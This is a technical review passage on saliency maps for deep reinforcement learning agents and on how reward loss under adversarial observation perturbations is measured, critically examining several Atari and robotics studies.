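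## Heat maps and spectra: seeing where an agent is sensitive

A difference image shows where the attacker changed an observation, while a sensitivity map shows where a change would most affect the victim's output. In the linear approximation used for L1 attacks, each input value contributes $g_i\delta_i$ to the change in an output, such as the preferred action's lead over the next best. A difference image plots the changes $\delta_i$, and a sensitivity map plots the gradients $g_i$ or a substitute for them. The two can look very different. The difference image of a gradient sign attack is equally strong everywhere, even if a few pixels near the ball cause most of the damage. A sensitive pixel that the attacker leaves alone doesn't appear in a difference image.

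Researchers usually show an agent's sensitivity as a heat map, or saliency map, over the game screen. Some maps use gradients, such as the Jacobian used in the feature attacks on StarCraft agents. Others are made by altering part of the observation and measuring the effect. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists blurring and object masking among the usual alterations.

### Blurring part of the screen

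Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret, so they blurred small regions instead. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M_{ij}$ a mask that is close to 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$I'_{ij} = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij},$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. It is blurred near $(i,j)$ and sharp elsewhere. The saliency of that location for the policy and for the value estimate is then

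$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac12 \big\| z(I) - z(I'_{ij}) \big\|^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac12 \big( V(I) - V(I'_{ij}) \big)^2,$$

where $z$ holds the logits, the raw action scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues computed this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces the work on an 80 by 80 frame from 6,400 evaluations to 256.

Blurring was chosen over a grey square because the square would add edges and a colour of its own, which the victim might respond to. For example, blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without adding a new object.

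Their A3C agent beat Pong's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching the games, they first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. Another possible explanation for the map is that the agent, which has a memory, relied on the ball's remembered path. The method blurs only the current frame, so such an agent could depend heavily on the ball and still react little when its latest position is blurred.

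Greydanus and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They added "hint" pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's preferred action, and trained agents to rely on them. The maps helped non-experts identify these agents.

The method has two limitations for studying attacks. Blurring a flat area changes nothing, so the empty background of Pong always scores zero, even though Huang and colleagues' attack added a fake ball there. The method also counts changes in the logits that don't affect behaviour. If all of the agent's six logits in Pong rise by 1, $S_\pi$ is 3, but the action probabilities stay the same.

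### Setting single pixels to zero

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, proposed two maps specifically to show vulnerability. Both set one pixel at a time to zero. Let $Z_{ij}(s)$ be the observation $s$ with pixel $(i,j)$ set to zero, and $a^*$ the victim's preferred action on $s$. The first map, KMAP, is

$$K(i,j) = Q(s, a^*) - Q\big(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(Z_{ij}(s), a)\big).$$

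The victim chooses an action from the altered observation, and KMAP values that action using the Q-values for the clean observation. If "up" has a clean Q-value of 0.9 and "stay" has 0.7, and zeroing a pixel makes the victim choose "stay", that pixel scores 0.2. If zeroing the pixel lowers every Q-value by 0.5 but "up" still has the highest, it scores 0. KMAP therefore ignores any change that doesn't alter the action, whereas the blur method counts such changes. Like attacks that target the lowest Q-value, KMAP depends on the accuracy of the victim's Q-values.

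The second map, HMAP, measures the change in the action probabilities, which come from a softmax of the Q-values:

$$H(i,j) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \pi\big(a \mid Z_{ij}(s)\big).$$

This score is a cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of the original probabilities plus the KL divergence between the original and new ones. It therefore doesn't fall to zero when the pixel has no effect. If the victim's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, even an irrelevant pixel scores 0.67. This background score is the same for every pixel and can hide the differences between them. Subtracting it would leave only the KL divergence.

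For both maps, Korkmaz sums the scores over the states the agent visits. The formulas give a row and column but no frame, so they don't show whether $Z_{ij}$ changes one frame of the stack or all four.

### How many pixels does a map highlight?

To measure how concentrated a map is, Korkmaz divides its L1 norm by its L2 norm:

$$S(K) = \frac{\|K\|_1}{\|K\|_2}.$$

If $k$ pixels share the same value $c$ and the rest are zero, the score is $kc/(c\sqrt{k}) = \sqrt{k}$. Squaring the score therefore gives an effective number of pixels. On an 84 by 84 map, the highest possible score is 84, which occurs when the map is uniform.

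A second score is the entropy of the map after a softmax over the whole map makes its entries add up to 1. Its maximum is log 7,056, or 8.86. As before, raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of pixels.

The table compares agents trained with ordinary double DQN to agents trained with a robust version of that algorithm by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The robust version adds a penalty during training if a perturbation of up to 1/255 per pixel could make another action look better. The effective-pixel columns are derived from Korkmaz's scores.

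| Game | Training | L1/L2 | Effective pixels | Entropy | Effective pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | ordinary | 53.7 | 2,887 | 8.83 | 6,827 |
| Freeway | robust | 20.5 | 419 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| BankHeist | ordinary | 38.4 | 1,475 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| BankHeist | robust | 4.9 | 24 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| RoadRunner | ordinary | 33.1 | 1,099 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| RoadRunner | robust | 11.3 | 128 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
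| Pong | ordinary | 49.8 | 2,480 | 8.86 | 7,055 |
| Pong | robust | 1.95 | 4 | 8.57 | 5,249 |

Both scores fall with robust training in every game, which supports Korkmaz's conclusion that robust agents have sparser maps. But the two scores give very different estimates of how sparse the maps are. In Pong, the robust agent's map has about 4 effective pixels by the first score and over 5,000 by the second. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's map has 1,475 by the first and one by the second.

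The disagreement arises because a softmax depends on the scale of the map. A map with a value of 1 at one pixel and 0 everywhere else is as sparse as possible, and its L1/L2 score is 1. Its softmax entropy, however, is 8.8615, almost the maximum, because $e^1$ is tiny next to the sum of 7,055 ones. Multiplying the map by 20 lowers the entropy to 0.0003, although the pattern hasn't changed. Since Korkmaz adds up the scores over states, recording more of the game also lowers the entropy. The L1/L2 score doesn't depend on scale, so it is the better measure of sparsity.

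Because the entropy depends on scale, the two scores together roughly indicate how high the peaks are. No pixel can have a total much above 1 for the ordinary Pong agent, while at least one pixel must have a total of about 5 for the robust agent. If the two maps cover similar numbers of states, the robust agent has fewer vulnerable pixels, but the most vulnerable one matters more.

A sparse KMAP can also mean that the agent is hard to fool. A pixel scores above zero only if changing it alters the action, so an agent that almost never changes its action will have an almost empty map. The sum of the map's entries would help distinguish a robust agent from one with a few serious weaknesses, but the paper doesn't report it.

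HMAP gives almost no information when measured by the first score. All eight values lie between 83.9 and 84, as expected if the background score makes up nearly the whole map.

### Where the sensitivity moves

Robust training also changes where the maps are bright. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent's KMAP highlights several rows in a part of the screen that the player can't reach, while the robust agent's highlights a column elsewhere. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the ordinary agent's map is brightest where the chicken moves, while the robust agent's shows a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises that robust training separates vulnerability from the features that matter for playing well. The grid could also come from the network's architecture, since convolutional layers whose filters move several pixels at a time treat some pixel positions differently from others.

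In BankHeist, Korkmaz finds that a similarly shaped pattern appears after robust training and concludes that the vulnerability remains. The ordinary agent's pattern lies on the fuel gauge, which makes sense because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. But the robust agent's pattern is in different columns of the image, 29 to 31 rather than 23 to 25, so the maps alone don't show that both agents are sensitive to the same feature.

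#### The spectrum of a perturbation

Korkmaz also compares the two kinds of agent without altering single pixels. For each agent, the Carlini-Wagner search finds the smallest perturbation that changes its action, with no pixel changing by as much as 1/255. Such perturbations exist for the robust agents too, although their training method is supposed to guarantee resistance up to that size. A Fourier transform then splits each perturbation into waves:

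$$\hat\delta(u,v) = \sum_{i,j} \delta_{ij}\, e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(ui+vj)/84}, \qquad E(f) = \sum_{\max(|u|,|v|)=f} |\hat\delta(u,v)|^2.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of times a wave repeats down and across the image, and $E(f)$ is the total energy of the waves for which the larger of $u$ and $v$ is $f$. Low frequencies appear as broad, smooth shading, and high frequencies appear as fine grain that changes from one pixel to the next.

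In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for robust agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for non-robust agents. Spectra have to be compared between agents because there are about $8f$ waves at each frequency $f$, so even random noise has more total energy at high frequencies.

A spectrum of this kind shows the texture of a perturbation but not its location. Shifting the whole pattern sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, doesn't change $E(f)$. A change to one pixel has equal energy in every wave, so a perturbation of a few scattered pixels would have a fairly flat spectrum. This makes the two findings about robust agents hard to reconcile. Their KMAPs highlight few pixels, but the smallest perturbations that fool them are relatively smooth. The bright pixels could form compact blocks, which have more energy at low frequencies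 than scattered pixels do, or the perturbations could fall on other pixels. Korkmaz doesn't measure how much the perturbations overlap with the bright pixels.

Later experiments tested whether robust agents are more sensitive to other kinds of change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered whole observations in simple ways, such as changing brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating by a few degrees or shifting by a pixel or two. Robust agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes. This supports the claim that robust training moves sensitivity rather than removing it. It does not show that sensitivity moves specifically towards low frequencies, because some of the changes also affect fine detail.

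The same experiments raise a problem for blur-based maps. Blurring each Pong observation with a 3 by 3 filter cut the return to −21, the lowest possible, compared with −20.8 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. These agents differ from those of Greydanus and colleagues, and the blur covered the whole screen. Even so, the result shows that besides removing information, blurring can produce an input that the agent handles badly because it has never encountered one like it.

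### One direction for a whole game

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaces altered pixels with gradients and combines them over many states. For each state $s_k$, let $g_k$ be the gradient of $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$ at $s = s_k$. This is the direction in which a small perturbation most quickly makes the preferred action less likely. The method then forms the matrix

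$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k g_k^{\top}$$

and finds its top eigenvector $G$, the single direction that best matches the gradients across all $n$ states. Since $G$ has one entry per input value, it can be drawn as an image.

A simple average of the gradients could hide a sensitive pixel. Suppose there are two pixels and two states, with gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their average is (0, 1), which leaves out the first pixel, although the victim is three times as sensitive to it as to the second. The signs don't cancel in $L$, which has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $G$ is (1, 0).

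To compare two sets of states, $S$ and $S'$, Korkmaz uses the ratio

$$\Lambda(S', S) = \frac{G_{S'}^{\top} L_S\, G_{S'}}{G_S^{\top} L_S\, G_S},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. It measures how well the direction found in $S'$ fits the gradients in $S$. In the two-pixel example, a direction of (0.8, 0.6) from another set of states would score (9 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.36)/9 = 0.68.

The table shows this ratio for ordinary agents. The first column compares two separate sets of unaltered games played by the same agent, and the other columns compare altered games with unaltered ones.

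| Game | No change | Carlini-Wagner | Nesterov momentum | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The first column provides a useful baseline that most heat map studies lack. In Pong, the direction from one set of unaltered games captures only half as much of the sensitivity in a second unaltered set as the second set's own direction does. A map made from a few Pong frames may therefore be unrepresentative.

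Every attack lowers the ratio further, some more than others. Korkmaz attributes the extra drop to changes in the features the victim is sensitive to. But an attacked agent also plays differently, so it reaches different states. A Pong agent that keeps missing the ball will have its paddle in unusual places, and its gradients would differ there even without a perturbation. Computing the gradients on the same recorded states, with and without the perturbations, would separate the two effects.

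For robust agents, $G$ is concentrated on fewer pixels, and these are different from the ones that matter for ordinary agents. This agrees with KMAP and doesn't depend on setting pixels to zero. The size of the gradient also varies more over time in RoadRunner and Freeway, so a robust agent may be stable at most moments and very sensitive at a few. In the spectra of $G$, the energy is spread more evenly across frequencies for robust agents, as one would expect of a direction concentrated on a few pixels. This differs from the earlier shift towards low frequencies.

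### Can a heat map explain an agent's behaviour?

The claim that an agent is aiming at the tunnel needs more evidence than a bright area on a heat map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims of this sort from 11 papers. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations with an A2C agent, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the state of the game itself:

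- In Breakout, the map was bright around a gap that the agent had opened in the wall of bricks, which suggested that it had learned to aim at such tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways, the brightness did not follow the tunnel consistently.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Replacing it with random numbers made the agent play worse, while other changes to the score did less harm, but the brightness stayed much the same in every case.
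- Enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Measurements showed almost no relation between brightness and distance, including when the experimenters moved the enemies themselves.

These tests undermine the explanations more than the maps. The Amidar map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how, or how much harm a given change would do. Atrey and colleagues also distinguish changes to the pixels alone from changes to the game, and place adversarial perturbations in the first group with most of the alterations used to make heat maps. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to claims about strategy, and a heat map could still be a good guide to which pixels an attacker should change.

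Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested the maps at the pixel level, comparing five methods on DQN agents in four games. They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should then change a lot. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the action. They depended much more on that layer when Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action instead of all actions.

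The second test starts with a blacked-out or randomised screen and restores 84 pixels at a time, starting with those that are brightest on the map. If the map is accurate, the agent's original output should return quickly. The map's score is the area under the resulting curve.

No method did well throughout, and the results depended heavily on what replaced the hidden pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.53 for random maps. When the hidden pixels were random noise, the same maps scored 0.54, below the 0.85 of random maps. Maps made with grey patches scored 2.98 on noise but only about the same as random maps on black. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows only how sensitive the agent is to a particular type of change. The same problem occurs in research on medical images, and *Faithful Faithfulness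 Evaluations* (2026) lists the replacement value and the size of the altered regions among the choices that affect such tests.

#### The case for using them

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defend gradient maps as a debugging tool. They used guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. One of their agents scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as a comparable agent, so its return did not reveal a fault. But the map for the part of the network that estimates state values was strong and chaotic, which led them to two programming errors there. A pure edge detector could not have found these errors, which counts against critics' claim that guided backpropagation merely finds edges in the image whatever the network has learned. Still, maps that can reveal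 a broken network may not be reliable about individual pixels in a working one.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides better evidence and responds directly to Atrey and colleagues' criticism. It adds up the saliency of each object over 50 observations, rather than interpreting single frames, and then tests what the totals imply. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total saliency for agents trained with DQN and a variant of it, but only about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the bricks made the DQN and DQN-variant agents fail almost completely but did not harm the A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

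The experiment used ten agents per algorithm, and three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. The maps separated vulnerable from robust agents before anyone changed the colours, which is a much stronger test than finding a plausible explanation for a bright area. But the experiment compared only four algorithms, which differ in other ways too. Recolouring a wall of bricks is also a large, visible change to one object, very different from a faint perturbation computed for the victim agent.

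### Does a zeroed pixel predict an adversarial one?

KMAP may not show which pixels an attack could exploit. It sets each pixel to zero, which changes the pixel by its full brightness, while many attacks change each pixel by less than 0.01. Because this can only darken a pixel, one that is already black scores zero, even if turning it white would fool the victim. Qu and colleagues' one-pixel attack can choose any of 256 brightness levels, but KMAP tests only one of them.

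The most serious difference is that KMAP changes pixels one at a time, while most attacks change many together. Suppose the victim's preferred action leads by 0.5, and each of 7,056 pixels has a brightness of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.01. Zeroing any one pixel shifts the lead by only 0.002, which doesn't change the action, so the KMAP is blank. A gradient sign attack with ε = 0.01 shifts the lead by 0.01 × 0.01 × 7,056 = 0.71 and changes the action. Now suppose only one pixel matters, with the same brightness but a gradient of 3. Zeroing it shifts the lead by 0.6, so it appears on the map, but an attacker who can change it by only 0.01 shifts the lead by 0.03 and fails.

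KMAP should therefore be a better guide to attacks that change a few pixels a lot than to attacks that change many pixels slightly. A gradient map, by contrast, is accurate for small changes but can be wrong about large ones.

An attack can also change the map itself. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues covered patches of a frame from a simulated task in which an arm reaches for a target, and measured how much the agent's action changed. They did this for clean and attacked versions of the same frame, with an L-infinity budget of 0.06. The table shows the share of total saliency that fell on the target, averaged over five attacks.

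| Agent | Clean | Attacked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 3.0% | 1.8% | 40% |
| Dreamer | 3.4% | 2.1% | 39% |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% | 2.5% | 29% |
| Dreamer-Pro | 3.7% | 2.8% | 24% |

The share fell for all four agents, so a map of the clean frame doesn't fully describe the agent under attack. But the size of the fall doesn't reliably indicate robustness. R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent on average across the benchmark, had the largest fall, and Dreamer-Pro, the least robust, had the smallest. Because all of these figures come from one frame of one task, Zhang and colleagues treat them as supplementary evidence.

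In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that nobody can fully verify a heat map of a neural network, because nobody knows the network's true reasons for its output. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that supports gradients and reproduces the original's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. Researchers can use it to test whether a saliency method correctly traces a pixel back to the memory or program code that produced it. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on an agent, but passing would be weaker evidence, since a games console works very differently from a trained network.

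A heat map can predict attacks without revealing the network's true reasons. To test whether a KMAP does, one could let an attacker change only its 28 brightest pixels and measure the loss of reward, then repeat the attack on 28 pixels chosen by gradient and again on 28 chosen at random from the same objects. Running the comparison with both large and small limits on the change per pixel would show which kinds of attack each map predicts. If changing the KMAP pixels reduced the reward no more than changing the random ones, the map would be of little use for finding weaknesses, however closely it followed the ball and paddles.

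## Measuring reward loss against perturbation size

Comparing attacks means weighing the damage each one does against the size of its perturbation. Most papers report both, using the victim's return under attack to measure damage. Both measurements depend on choices that can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

### Raw and normalised loss

The raw reward loss is $G_0 - G_\delta$, the victim's average return without an attack minus its average return under attack. It is in the game's own points, so it can't be compared between games. Researchers normalise it in two main ways:

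$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{G_0 - G_\delta}{G_0}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{range}} = \frac{G_0 - G_\delta}{G_0 - G_{\min}},$$

where $G_{\min}$ is the lowest return possible in the task.

The relative loss $\Delta_{\text{rel}}$ assumes that the lowest possible return is zero, which is wrong for any task with negative returns. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, use it with the sign reversed. One of their simulated robots, Ant, collects 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under attack, a relative loss of 158%. The relative loss also changes if a constant is added to every episode's return. A Pong victim whose return falls from 20 to −10 has a relative loss of 150%. If every game started with a bonus of 21 points, the same play would give returns of 41 and 11, a relative loss of 73%. The range-based loss is 73%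 in both cases.

Yu and Sun's results for advRL-GAN, the attack that redraws each observation, show how much the choice matters.

| Game | No attack | Attacked | Lowest possible | Raw loss | Relative loss | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.83 | 38.23 | 0 | 307.60 | 89% | 89% |
| Pong | 20.62 | −12.07 | −21 | 32.69 | 159% | 79% |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,766.7 | 0 | 1,493.3 | 46% | 46% |

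The attack looks most damaging in Chopper Command by raw loss, in Pong by relative loss and in Breakout by share of the range. Share of the range is the most reliable of the three measures, but an attack may not be able to push the return down to the floor. Even random button presses score some points in Chopper Command, so a floor of zero overstates the possible damage. The return of a policy trained to lose, such as Qiaoben and colleagues' deceptive policies, would be a more realistic floor.

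Even a normalised reward loss is hard to interpret without the victim's clean return, because a victim that plays badly without an attack can still have a small loss. Li, Lv and colleagues compare ordinary agents with agents trained against a worst-case attacker. In Ant, the agent trained against the attacker loses less than 4% of its return under the worst of six attacks, but it collects only 1,709 without an attack, less than a third of the ordinary agent's return. An agent that stood still and earned the same small reward whatever it observed would have no loss.

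### The curve of return against budget

A loss at one budget is a single point on a curve. Let $G(\epsilon)$ be the lowest average return that any attacker with budget ε can cause. This curve can only fall or stay level as the budget grows. One can fix a budget and read off the loss, or fix a loss $L$ and read off the smallest budget that reaches it:

$$\epsilon^*(L) = \min\{\epsilon : G_0 - G(\epsilon) \ge L\}.$$

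Schott and colleagues note that attacks on a single output involve the same choice. The smallest budget is the more useful measure when attacks are strong, because two attacks that both reduce a Pong victim's score to the minimum of −21 differ only in the budget they needed to do it.

Loss divided by size is a poor single measure of "efficiency" because it depends mostly on which size the tester chose. In Yu and Sun's Pong tests, the fast gradient sign method with full access to the victim lowered the victim's score to −20.70 with ε = 0.001 and to −21 with ε = 0.003. The loss grew from 41.32 to 41.62 while ε tripled, so the ratio fell by two thirds, although the attack and the victim were the same. At a very small size such as 0.00001, a half-point difference due to chance gives a ratio of 50,000.

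The ratio can also rank a stronger attack lower. In Breakout, the Carlini-Wagner attack with full access cut the victim's score to 3.50, while advRL-GAN cut it to 38.23. But per unit of Yu and Sun's distance measure, the Carlini-Wagner attack removed 96 points and advRL-GAN removed 324. These figures don't show which attack would do more damage at the same distance, which is the comparison that matters.

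The reward curves of different agents can also cross. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, agents fine-tuned against perturbations of one fixed size were robust to that size but not to much smaller or larger ones. A test at a single size would therefore favour whichever agent had trained near it.

The paper's own method limits the attacker by reward instead of by size alone. At each state $s$ and action $a$, the attack must satisfy

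$$Q_{\text{attacked}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big],$$

where each $Q$ is the best value available to an agent that has adapted to the conditions. With α = 0.6, the attack can remove at most 40% of the gap between no attack and the worst one. It can then use large perturbations where the agent has room to recover, and must use small ones where a single mistake is fatal, such as on a narrow bridge.

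A trained network estimates the largest size that meets the condition. Lower values of α produced larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. For HalfCheetah agents fine-tuned for 30 million steps, α = 0.6 gave the best curve overall, though agents trained for one particular size sometimes did slightly better at that size. The experiments cover one robot task with three training runs per setting.

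#### The area under the curve

Mohan and colleagues score each curve by its area, as *ARB4WM* does, but relative to the agent's own clean return, so a score of 1 means that the attack had no effect. They test five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each, and 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. These are the scores without a defence:

| Task | Agent | Gradient sign | Projected gradient | Few features (JSMA) |
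|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Lunar Lander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway driving | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway driving | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway driving | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

Mohan and colleagues warn that the PPO agent's scores above 1 in Lunar Lander don't indicate robustness. That agent plays poorly, so perturbations sometimes help it, and dividing by a weak clean result exaggerates every change. With one defence on, its score falls to −16.6. The PPO agent on the highway scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. An agent that took the same action whatever it observed would also score 1.000, so this may not be useful robustness either.

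The rows also use different perturbation limits. The library limits the L-infinity norm for agents with discrete actions and the L2 norm for agents with continuous ones. In Lunar Lander, where an observation has eight numbers, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.14. The DQN agent therefore faced larger perturbations than the SAC agent at the same ε, but still lost less reward under projected gradient descent.

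Surprisingly, a single gradient step harmed the DQN agent more than ten steps did. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step is enough to cross into a region where the agent acts differently. The library's default settings may also contribute. They make each of the ten steps ε/10 long, so an input value changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. The ten-step attack may therefore leave part of its budget unused.

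The area under the curve also doesn't show the curve's shape. One agent might keep its full return up to half the maximum budget and then drop to zero, while another loses half its return to the smallest perturbation and nothing more after that. Both score 0.5, but someone who expects only small perturbations should strongly prefer the first agent.

### What advRL-GAN's distance measures

Yu and Sun give perturbation sizes as an L1 distance in units of 0.0001. Their Pong results show that this distance is the mean change per value. The gradient sign method with ε = 0.003 has a distance of 30.00 units, or 0.003, whereas the sum over an observation's 28,224 values would be about 85. In Breakout, advRL-GAN's distance of 0.95 units is therefore a mean change of 0.000095 per value, about a fortieth of one brightness level.

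A mean can't reveal how many values changed. Three attacks on the same Breakout victim, all with full access, have almost the same distance:

| Attack | Largest change | Values changed (estimate) | Steps attacked | Distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 0.0003 | 65% | all | 1.95 | 55.30 |
| Gradient sign after a random step | 0.0006 | 33% | all | 1.96 | 34.40 |
| Gradient sign on random frames | 0.0003 | 65% | half | 1.94 | 76.11 |

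The estimates follow from how the attacks work. The attack in the middle row first moves every value by 0.0003 in a random direction, then by another 0.0003 in the direction given by the gradient. The two moves are in the same direction for about half the values, which change by 0.0006, and cancel for the rest. The attack so changes about half as many values as the plain gradient sign method, but each by twice as much. The distance is the same, but the victim keeps 34 points instead of 55.

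The bottom row shows that the distance doesn't reflect temporal sparsity either. It is 1.94 when half the frames are attacked and 1.95 when all of them are, so Yu and Sun must be averaging over only the attacked frames. Over the whole game, the half-rate attack would average 0.97, almost the same as advRL-GAN, which perturbs every frame.

#### How reliable are the figures?

The Pong table lists a return of −22 for the gradient sign method with a random step and ε = 0.003, which is impossible because the game's minimum is −21. The −22 may be a misprint for −21.

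Yu and Sun say that all results are averages over ten trials, but some of the scores can't be averages of ten games. Breakout scores are whole numbers, so the mean of ten games has at most one decimal place, yet one reported score is 38.23. In Chopper Command, where points come in hundreds, one entry (2,714.3) is consistent with a mean over seven games and another (2,337.5) with a mean over eight. Either a trial can contain several games or the number of games varies between entries.

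The tables give no measure of spread, so chance could explain the small differences Yu and Sun report between advRL-GAN and the best transfer attack. In Breakout, the agent scored 38.23 under advRL-GAN and 44.40 under the best transfer attack. In Chopper Command, the scores were 1,766.7 and 1,890.

The Pong result is much clearer, since the best transferred attack left the victim with a reward of 19.50 and advRL-GAN left it with −12.07. But some of advRL-GAN's advantage may come from training on the victim's own responses, which the transferred attacks didn't use.

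#### The ablation

To find out what each part of advRL-GAN contributes, Yu and Sun removed one part at a time and retrained the attack. They report the changes in return and distance, which give these totals for Pong:

| Version | Return | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −12.07 | 1.55 |
| Without the discriminator | −20.67 | 29.65 |
| Without the worst-action loss | 20.53 | 5.15 |
| Without the latent-code loss | 20.93 | 7.55 |
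| Without the size penalty | 20.13 | 17.25 |

Without the discriminator, the attack makes the victim lose nearly every point it could lose, but the perturbations are 19 times larger than the complete attack's. The other three reduced versions barely affect the victim, even though their perturbations are 3 to 11 times larger.

Yu and Sun conclude that every part of the attack helps. That is plausible, but they don't report repeated training runs, and attacks trained by reinforcement learning sometimes fail by chance. One failed run would look the same as a run without an essential part. The results also vary between games. Removing the latent-code loss raised the victim's return by 33.0 points in Pong, nearly the whole effect of the attack, but by only 2.8 points in Breakout.

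### Why a measured loss is only a lower bound

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines a victim's "robustness gap" as its value without an attack minus its value under the strongest possible attacker. Apart from sampling error, the loss measured under any particular attack is a lower bound on this gap.

The bound can be very loose, as two attacks trained by reinforcement learning show. SA-RL trains a network to output the false observations directly, rewarding it with the negative of the victim's reward. PA-AD is the director-and-actor attack described earlier. Li, Lv and colleagues ran both against ordinary agents, along with four attacks that don't train an adversary in this way. Each column of the table uses one victim type and one budget.

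| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
| Guided by the victim's value estimates | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| Largest change in action | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

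The first three attacks reduce the Walker2d agent's return by at most 3%, while PA-AD reduces it by 93% with the same budget, so a tester who stopped after those three would greatly underestimate the possible loss. Neither learned adversary is always stronger, and in Hopper even Robust Sarsa does slightly more damage than PA-AD.

The damage a learned attack does also depends on how well the attacker was trained. PA-AD beat the fast gradient sign method in every game in its original Atari tests, but when He and colleagues reran it on Breakout with full access, it did less damage than that method to all four victims. A weak result from a learned attack may therefore mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker was badly trained.

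Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give an extreme example. Their victim agent tries to reach a reward in a small two-dimensional world while avoiding bombs. Its average return was 4.08 without an attack and 4.06 under ten steps of projected gradient descent, so it looked almost perfectly robust. The gradient attack changed the victim's preferred action in 28% of the states it visited, but not in the states that mattered for its return. Two attackers matched to the victim's decision rule, one using search and the other trained by reinforcement learning, cut the return to −20.75 and −18.12 respectively.

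Reward loss also depends on what the attacker knows. In a grid version of the task, one defended agent keeps a list of the positions it could be in and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. Attackers reduced its average return to −159 when they couldn't see this list and to −435 when they could.

Even those attackers were far from optimal. With no attack, the same agent averages −687, because it is so cautious that it often wanders until time runs out. An attacker can always show the true position, so the best possible attacker would leave the agent with −687 or less. The agent scored higher than that against the trained attackers, so they were in effect helping it. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore also report each trained agent's worst result across 21 attackers and no attack, which averages −744.

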